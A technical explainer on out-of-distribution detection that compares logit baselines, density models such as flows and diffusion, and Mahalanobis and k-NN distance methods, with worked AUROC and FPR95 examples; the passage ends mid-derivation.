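# Out-of-distribution detection for language and vision models: density, distance and retrieval-based methods compared

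## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person instead of answering. Most classifiers cannot reject inputs by themselves. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs splits its confidence between those two labels for any picture, so it labels a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. Similarly, a bank's text assistant that sorts every message into one of its request types will put a request for a pancake recipe under card payments or lost PINs. A detector gives each input a numerical score, and the system rejects any input whose score falls below a chosen threshold. From here on, a higher score always means that the input looks more like the model's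 training data.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the model's own data and falls under the same set of labels or tasks. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and usually none of the model's labels fits it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if it hardly overlaps with the ID distribution. Formally, for any share δ below 1, some region of possible inputs and labels must contain more than δ of the OOD distribution's probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. A picture of a car is OOD for a data set of labelled animals, because a car with its label has probability zero there. A sentence unrelated to films is likewise OOD for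 a model that rates film reviews.

An input can differ from the training data in content or appearance. Semantic shift is a change in what the input is about, such as a class that never occurred in training. Covariate shift is a change in appearance or style that doesn't affect the correct label, so the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

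Most research aims to detect only semantic shift, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A blurred dog therefore still counts as ID, since a dog classifier ought to label it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that engineers design networks so that their predictions do not change under shifts like blur, which makes those predictions unlikely to reveal such shifts. Yang and colleagues note that medical imaging can be an exception, because an operator may want answers only for images just like the training data, in which case any departure is worth flagging.

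Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it, but there is no agreed way to measure the difference. *COOkeD* (2025) calls a set near if it differs from the ID data only in content, and far if it also differs in look. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues used content to classify photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and digits and textures as far. ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, is too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the sets were grouped.

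Anomaly detection is a related task that looks for departures from a single notion of normal, such as a scratched part on an assembly line, without distinguishing between normal classes. Open-set recognition has the same goal as OOD detection for classifiers and differs mainly in how researchers usually test it, by splitting the classes of one data set into known and unknown.

The definition has since become looser for large pretrained models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from so much material that its training data are no longer a useful guide to which images are OOD. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore define an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

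### Foreign, out of scope, or wrong

That newer definition is close to what an operator means by scope, which is the set of inputs a deployed service should handle. The operator decides the scope, and it need not match the training data. Neither scope nor similarity to the training data determines whether the model's answer will be right. People confuse these three properties because they often coincide, but an input can have any one of them without another.

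A model can classify an out-of-distribution input correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) progressively brightened the test images of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 and accepted every original would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and would still let through the roughly 6% of originals that the classifier gets wrong. No point on the brightness scale marks where the training distribution ends.

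An input can be within a system's intended scope and still be unlike the training data. For example, a bank that launches a travel card wants its assistant to handle questions about the card, even though the training data contains none. Hodge and colleagues describe a milder case from driving, in which a rare European road sign is within a European car's operating domain but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. A Chinese road sign is outside that domain.

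An input can also be out of scope even if the model would answer it correctly. If the bank's assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, it will probably write a good pancake recipe when asked, but the bank does not want it to.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong answers it stops, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which a model's output depends.) Their objection is strongest for covariate shift, where the model may still answer correctly. When the shift is semantic, as with a frog shown to a cat-dog classifier, no available label is correct, so rejecting the input loses no correct answer. Even then, a perfect OOD detector lets through every mistake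 on ID inputs.

### Where the score comes from

Nearly all detectors use numbers that a neural network already computes. The main body of the network, the encoder, turns an image or a sentence into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding or "features". Inputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together. In a classifier, the last layer converts the embedding into one logit per class, an unnormalised score that is higher when the class fits the input better.

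A generative model instead provides a likelihood, which is the probability or probability density that the fitted model assigns to the input. For text, this is usually expressed as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity is higher for unexpected text. For example, a language model that gives every token of a sentence a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that sentence.

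Density methods fit a probability model to ID inputs, or to their embeddings, and use the likelihood as the score, rejecting inputs with low likelihood. This is the most direct reading of "distribution", and it needs no class labels.

Distance methods summarize the training embeddings, typically with one mean per class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input scores high if its embedding lies close to a mean. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the data vary little.

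Retrieval methods store the embeddings themselves in a reference bank instead of summarizing them. The detector's score is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest stored example, called the k-NN distance, with the sign reversed so that closer inputs score higher. This is also a distance method under Yang and colleagues' broad definition. Using a bank requires far fewer assumptions about the shape of the data than using a summary, but the bank grows with every stored example, while a summary stays small.

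### Three baselines that need only the logits

A simpler option is to use the classifier's own output, and any more elaborate detector has to beat it to be worth the trouble. The three common versions are all post-hoc, meaning that an engineer can add them to a finished model without retraining it. For a classifier with K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, they are:

- maximum softmax probability: the largest of the values exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]
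- maximum logit: the largest z_k
- energy score: log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The softmax version comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a detector does not necessarily need a model of p(x). In the 2016 paper, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so its confidence was useless as a measure of certainty. It was still useful for detecting noise, because a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

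*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that when a classifier has many similar classes, it spreads its probability over several of them, which lowers its confidence even on familiar images. The paper proposed using the maximum logit instead, which is the largest class score before softmax normalizes the scores. This made a clear difference on ImageNet-1K but almost none on CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) still used the maximum logit as its reference point.

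The energy score is the proposal of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They borrow the term from physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones, and take the negative energy so that a higher score means more ID-like. (Their formula also has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.)

The three can disagree. For example, a classifier with the classes husky, wolf and cat might receive a clear picture of a husky, a picture of a husky that looks much like a wolf, and a picture of an aeroplane.

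| Input | Logits (husky, wolf, cat) | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky (ID) | 8, 3, 1 | 0.99 | 8 | 8.01 |
| Wolf-like husky (ID) | 8, 7.5, 1 | 0.62 | 8 | 8.47 |
| Aeroplane (OOD) | 5, 0, −2 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |

For the aeroplane, exp(5) + exp(0) + exp(−2) is about 149.5, so the maximum softmax probability is 148.4/149.5, or 0.99, and the energy score is log 149.5, or 5.01. Each of the aeroplane's logits is 3 lower than the clear husky's, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the two pictures get the same maximum softmax probability. The wolf-like husky scores below the aeroplane on that measure, while maximum logit and energy both rank the aeroplane last.

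Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that shared increase. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number have softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

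They also argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the input, a claim that should be treated with some caution. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an input leaves the ordinary classification loss unchanged, so training does not determine the level of the energy score, and nothing guarantees that the score follows p(x). The energy score is also close to the maximum logit. For K classes, the two differ by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes.

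### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Researchers usually judge a detector on a mix of ID and OOD test inputs, using two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

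Take 20 ID and 10 OOD inputs with these invented scores:

- ID: 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 86, 85, 83, 81, 79, 77, 74, 72, 69, 66, 61, 54, 38
- OOD: 78, 64, 57, 49, 45, 41, 33, 27, 20, 12

Pairing each of the 20 ID inputs with each of the 10 OOD inputs gives 200 pairs. Twelve ID scores are higher than the OOD score of 78, 17 are higher than 64, and 18 are higher than 57. The OOD scores 49, 45 and 41 are each lower than 19 ID scores, and the remaining four are lower than all 20. The ID input therefore has the higher score in 12 + 17 + 18 + (3 × 19) + (4 × 20) = 184 pairs, so AUROC is 184/200, or 92%.

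To compute FPR95, we set the threshold at 54 so that the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. It also accepts three of the ten OOD inputs, with scores of 78, 64 and 57, so FPR95 is 30%. The detector has this error rate even though its AUROC is above 90%, which is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated detectors with the same perfect AUROC, some with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and others with almost none. When the gap is narrow, a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. Both figures also apply only to the pair of ID and OOD data sets used to measure them. For example, ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The threshold that accepted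 95% of ID images also accepted 4.3% of one OOD set of object photographs, 11.4% of a set of scenes and 50.9% of a set of house numbers.

Papers differ on which class they call positive. The definition above follows Liu and colleagues in calling ID positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues call OOD positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the invented list, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD inputs means catching all ten. The threshold must rise above 78, which puts eight of the 20 ID inputs below it, and FPR95 is 40% instead of 30%. AUROC is 92% under both conventions, provided that the scores change sign along with the labels. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch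 between the two versions of FPR95 without mentioning it.

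## Why do density models give some foreign images a high probability?

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting a neural network's inputs when their density p(x) is low, because the network had few training examples in those regions and its answers there deserve little trust. Good density models for images arrived only with deep learning. When researchers tested Bishop's method with them, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to images of animals and vehicles.

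### How a model assigns a density to an image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Several kinds of generative model define a probability density over such a space.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts an image's colour values in a fixed order, each from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}), where d is the number of values.

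A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the vectors of the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the vector. The second, the volume term, measures how much f expands the space around x. It is included because a region that f expands takes up a larger share of the Gaussian.

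A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training objective gives only a lower bound on log p(x). But the trained network also defines a smooth path from each image to a point of pure noise. Adding the Gaussian log-density of that endpoint to the expansion accumulated along the path gives log p(x) almost exactly. Variational autoencoders, an older family of models, give only a lower bound.

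Papers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by d. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers score higher than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

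The whole histogram of OOD likelihoods lay to the right of the ID one, so outliers do not explain these averages. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. Glow models trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, also did so when tested on house numbers. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

A density model that gives foreign images a higher probability than familiar ones is far worse than chance at detecting them. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured an AUROC of 2.6% for ResFlow, a flow model, when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was foreign. Reversing the score would raise this to 97.4%, but it would ruin detection when the same kind of flow is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is foreign. In that case, the ordinary likelihood reaches 99.7%.

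### Simple images and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term was responsible. In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 pictures, but adding the volume term reversed the order. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still got a higher probability than CIFAR-10 pictures.

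With the simpler version, they could approximate the gap mathematically. If two data sets have the same mean, the difference in average log-likelihood depends on their variances. The variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. The formula gives the difference in each channel a positive weight, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the parameters of the flow. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, but it also predicts that moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and it did. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

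Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a more general account in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the fitted model. Then:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which is high for varied, detailed data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. For likelihood to work, the left side should be positive. It turns negative when the OOD data are so much simpler than the ID data that the difference in entropy outweighs the model's poor fit to the OOD data.

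Even a perfect model can give OOD points a higher density than ID points. Suppose the ID data follow P, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and the OOD data follow Q, the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation. KL(Q‖P) is 318 nats (units of natural-log probability), and the entropy of Q is 693 nats lower than that of P. The average log-density of ID points minus that of OOD points is therefore 318 − 693 = −375 nats, so OOD points average 375 nats higher.

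Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy directly by adding random noise to the house numbers but not to the CIFAR-10 pictures. AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 100% at a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. Noise can thus move an image from one end of the ranking to the other without changing its subject.

### High density, hardly any probability

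Distinguishing density from probability makes the result less surprising. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies far from the centre of a distribution.

In the same 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the log-density at the origin is about −919 nats. A typical sample lies about √1000, or 31.6, units from the origin, where the log-density is lower by half the squared distance, or 500 nats. The density at the origin is therefore about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample. Yet the probability that a sample lands within 20 units of the origin is below 10⁻⁶⁸, because that region has so little volume compared with the shell around it.

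Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. It contains the points whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that images of house numbers, like the origin of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, have high density but lie outside the typical set. They note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number, and that a model of clothing gives its highest density to an all-black image that it never generates. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalized typicality test works well in the usual experiments. The paper concludes that the failures of likelihood are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model.

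Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typical-set explanation, which assumes that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures has high density at images of house numbers. They argue that practically no house number could have come from the source of CIFAR-10, so the true density there should be close to zero. A model that assigns house numbers a high density is therefore wrong, and even a very small estimation error can be enough to cause this.

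The figures for Glow show that a model can give foreign images a high density with a tiny share of its probability. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers. If a CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers no density, and we mix in the SVHN model with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a house number needs about 332 more bits than under the SVHN model alone, or 0.11 per dimension. The total is about 2.17 bits per dimension, still far below the 3.46 of a CIFAR-10 picture. In practice, the mixture would never generate a house number, and its training loss would not differ measurably from that of the original CIFAR-10 model.

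The two explanations are therefore more alike than they seem. Maximum-likelihood training penalizes only the error in probability, which is negligible even though the error in density is enormous, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to remove the error.

Averaging over models may not remove the problem either. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes it to fitting a single best set of parameters, which ignores the many other settings that could explain the same data. But when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting points, the gap hardly changed, which suggests that the models share the same error.

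### What flows learn from pixels

If training does not determine the density a model assigns to foreign images, something else must. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the model's architecture determines it.

Maximum likelihood does not determine how high a model's density is at OOD images. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of OOD images, there is another density with exactly the same training likelihood and arbitrarily high values at the OOD images. To construct it, one keeps the original density inside balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability together, and moves all the remaining probability into tiny neighbourhoods of the OOD images.

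Their explanation of where flows put this spare probability starts from the coupling layer, the building block of RealNVP and Glow. Such a layer copies one part of the image, x_a, and uses it to transform the other part, x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

A small neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The layer's volume term is the sum of the s values, so a large s raises the likelihood. But a large s also magnifies what remains of the pixel values after the shift, which moves the final vector away from the dense part of the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only if −t predicts the hidden pixels accurately.

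Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict a pixel well from the pixels around it. This works on clothing, digits, faces and house numbers, and best on large plain areas. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothing. The way the network predicts pixels therefore leads it to give simple images a higher probability.

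Kirichenko and colleagues tested the explanation by making this kind of prediction harder. They first had each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so that neighbouring pixels helped little. This restriction failed because one layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer retrieved it. They then tried two stronger restrictions, a mask that forces information through three layers before it can return and a narrow bottleneck inside the small networks. When the flow was trained on FashionMNIST, each of these gave clothing a higher average probability than digits. When it was trained on CelebA, house numbers still received a slightly higher probability than faces under both restrictions.

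When flows were trained to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another, they separated the two, so lack of capacity does not explain why they give some foreign images a high probability. This training requires examples of the foreign data, which the basic method does not use.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A further difficulty is that the ranking of points by density depends on how they are represented, even if a model estimates the density perfectly.

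If waiting times x in minutes have the density e^(−x), a wait of half a minute has density 0.61 and a wait of two minutes has density 0.14, so the longer wait looks more unusual. If we describe the same waits by their rate, 1/x, the change-of-variables formula gives the density x²e^(−x), which is 0.15 for the half-minute wait and 0.54 for the two-minute wait. The shorter wait now looks more unusual, although the events and their probabilities are the same.

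Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) give a practical version for images in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, where the outcome can depend on whether the pixels are stored as red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and value.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) works out when density is the best score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking orders inputs by the ratio of OOD density to ID density. If the OOD density is constant, this ratio depends only on the ID density, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. In pixel coordinates, a constant OOD density means that the foreign images are coloured static, with every pixel value equally likely, and few operators need to detect those. In other coordinates,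 the same assumption might describe more realistic foreign images, which is one reason for computing density outside pixel space.

The choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation, however. The PixelCNN in the original experiments also ranked house numbers first, even though it assigned probabilities to discrete colour values, and relabelling a discrete image does not change its probability.

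### Three repairs

The typicality test rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M images it computes

| (1/M) · Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds a limit, which comes from repeatedly resampling held-out ID images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, Nalisnick and colleagues detected 42% of house-number batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10.

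The test fails when ID and OOD images have similar likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. When CIFAR-10 was ID and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was OOD, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. The results also depend on the type of model. When models trained on clothing were tested on pictures of letters, the test detected all batches of 25 with a variational autoencoder but only 1% with PixelCNN.

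Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to backgrounds, which make up most of an image and dominate its likelihood. They train a second model on ID images that they have corrupted with random changes, so that it learns general background statistics but little about objects. The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models give the background the same likelihood, it cancels, and the difference reflects the object.

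Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, correct for simplicity with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits, their score, with the sign turned so that higher means more ID-like, is

log₂ p(x) + L(x)

A plain image has a high likelihood but compresses to a small file, so the two effects offset each other. The combined score is also a likelihood ratio, because a code of L(x) bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The compressor takes the place of the background model.

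Kim and Yoon ran versions of all three repairs on single images with the same type of flow. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of their ten pairs, with the ID set named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CelebA / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 1.6 | 63.5 | 99.7 | 58.2 | 97.9 |
| Typicality | 88.7 | 94.9 | 36.3 | 99.4 | 60.8 | 96.9 |
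| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 44.6 | 70.2 | 96.4 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| Complexity correction | 79.4 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 99.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 |

All three repairs help greatly on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but each falls below chance on some other pair. The last column shows why the complexity correction can make detection worse. Clothing is more complex than digits, so a flow trained on digits already gives clothing a low likelihood. The correction then adds a large L(x) to the score of the images it should reject. An operator who doesn't know whether foreign images will be simpler or more complex than the ID data can't tell which repair will help.

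### From pixels to embeddings

Better generative models have not solved the problem in pixel space. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion model's likelihood on 12 pairs of image sets. AUROC was 54.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 58.4% on average.

The paper's own method keeps the diffusion model but drops the likelihood. It adds noise to an image and measures how widely the plausible clean versions spread around the model's best reconstruction, using the largest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The spread tends to be larger for OOD images, and average AUROC rises to 86.9%, but AUROC is still only 65.2% when CIFAR-100 is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD.

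Montazeran and Köthe also use the gradient of the likelihood instead of its value. The gradient indicates how strongly one training step on an image would change each layer of the model. They report nearly perfect AUROC on most dataset pairs, even with Glow models that they had stopped training early. Their method can score single images or batches of five, and batches make the task easier.

Other researchers still use the likelihood but compute it on a representation of the image instead of its pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training a flow on embeddings from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For flows trained on the embeddings of faces or house numbers, AUROC was close to 100%. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 embeddings and tested against SVHN, it was 73%, so detection was still unreliable, but the flow no longer tended to give the foreign images the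 higher likelihood. The embeddings had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so the lower dimension alone can hardly explain the improvement.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea at a larger scale in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They passed ImageNet-1K images through a fixed encoder, trained a small diffusion model on the embeddings, and scored new images by the likelihood of their embeddings. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card and needed no labels. The table shows the average AUROC (%) over four OOD sets for this likelihood and for k-NN distance on the same embeddings.

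| Encoder | Encoder trained with labels? | Diffusion likelihood | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| DINO | No | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| DINOv2 | No | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| ViT | Yes | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| Swin | Yes | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| DeiT | Yes | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| BiT | Yes | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| RepVGG | Yes | 82.0 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 83.2 | 89.7 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed, and the ViT result supports this. A version that also uses the class labels reaches 96.4% with that encoder, the best result of the methods they compared on it, and has an FPR95 of 17.1%. However, the likelihood results vary by 31 points across the nine encoders, while likelihood and k-NN distance never differ by more than 6.5 points on the same encoder. The k-NN distance does better on seven of the nine. Detection therefore depends mostly on the encoder. The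 supervised encoders were also trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, so they could already distinguish many objects outside the 1,000 ID classes.

Medical images show the same dependence. When Ding and colleagues treated tissue without tumours as ID and tissue with tumours as OOD, detection by likelihood reached 89.4% on embeddings from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but 61.3% on embeddings from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

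A good encoder does not make up for a poor density estimate. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on embeddings from ResNet-18 classifiers in the OpenOOD benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the likelihood scored 93.3% against SVHN, so the reversal did not occur. It averaged 87.3% on near-OOD and 91.7% on far-OOD images, slightly below the 90.6% and 93.0% of k-NN distance. With ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, the likelihood averages fell to 52.2% and 63.8%, while k-NN distance on the same embeddings reached 81.6% and 93.2%.

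The embeddings evidently contained the necessary information, but the density model failed to use it. Even a simple Gaussian with independent dimensions did better, with 70.9% and 77.2%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. Ding and colleagues likewise found, on DINOv2 embeddings, that models that fit held-out ID data better were better detectors.

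Kim and Yoon instead keep the flow in pixel space. Following the entropy explanation, they add noise to every test image, and more noise to those that look foreign. To measure how foreign an image looks, they embed it with an encoder trained on ImageNet and find λ, its highest cosine similarity to a bank of stored ID embeddings. The noise has a standard deviation of α(1 − λ), where α is a constant, and the score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. AUROC was at least 92% on all ten dataset pairs and 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

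Yet λ alone, without the flow, did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs. In another variant, Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, and the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 99.4%. The only information about the image that reached the flow was the noise level, which the encoder had set.

To show that the flow can still contribute, they replaced λ with random numbers that separate ID from OOD images at only about 76%. Adding the flow raised this to 78–82%. But the ID set in that test was SVHN, and the flow's likelihood for the original, noise-free images already separates the same three pairs at over 99%.

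## How does Mahalanobis distance detect foreign inputs, and when does it break?

The Mahalanobis detector is also a density model, but it is much simpler than a flow or a diffusion model. It models the embeddings of each class as a single Gaussian and rejects an input whose embedding is far from every Gaussian. Fitting it only requires computing averages over the training set. It is among the best detectors known for some image classifiers but accepts plain black images as photographs when used with others.

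### One Gaussian per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the method for finished classifiers. Let z be the embedding that enters the classifier's last layer. The detector needs two things from the training set:

- the mean μ_c of each class c, which is the average embedding of its training examples
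- one covariance matrix S for all classes, which is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, using the mean of each example's own class

The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to class c, and the score, are then:

M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

score(z) = −min_c M_c(z)

The inverse of S rescales each direction. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, a class has its mean at (0, 0), and S is diagonal with variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. But the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the class is Gaussian, 95% of its points have a squared distance below 5.99, and a threshold set there accepts the first point and rejects the second.

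The distance is also a log-density in disguise. For a Gaussian class,

log p(z | c) = −½ M_c(z) + constant

The constant depends only on S and the number of dimensions, so it is the same for every class. The class with the nearest mean therefore has the highest density. In the example, the density at (2, 0) is about 1,800 (e^7.5) times the density at (0, 2).

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to softmax. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

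M_c(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

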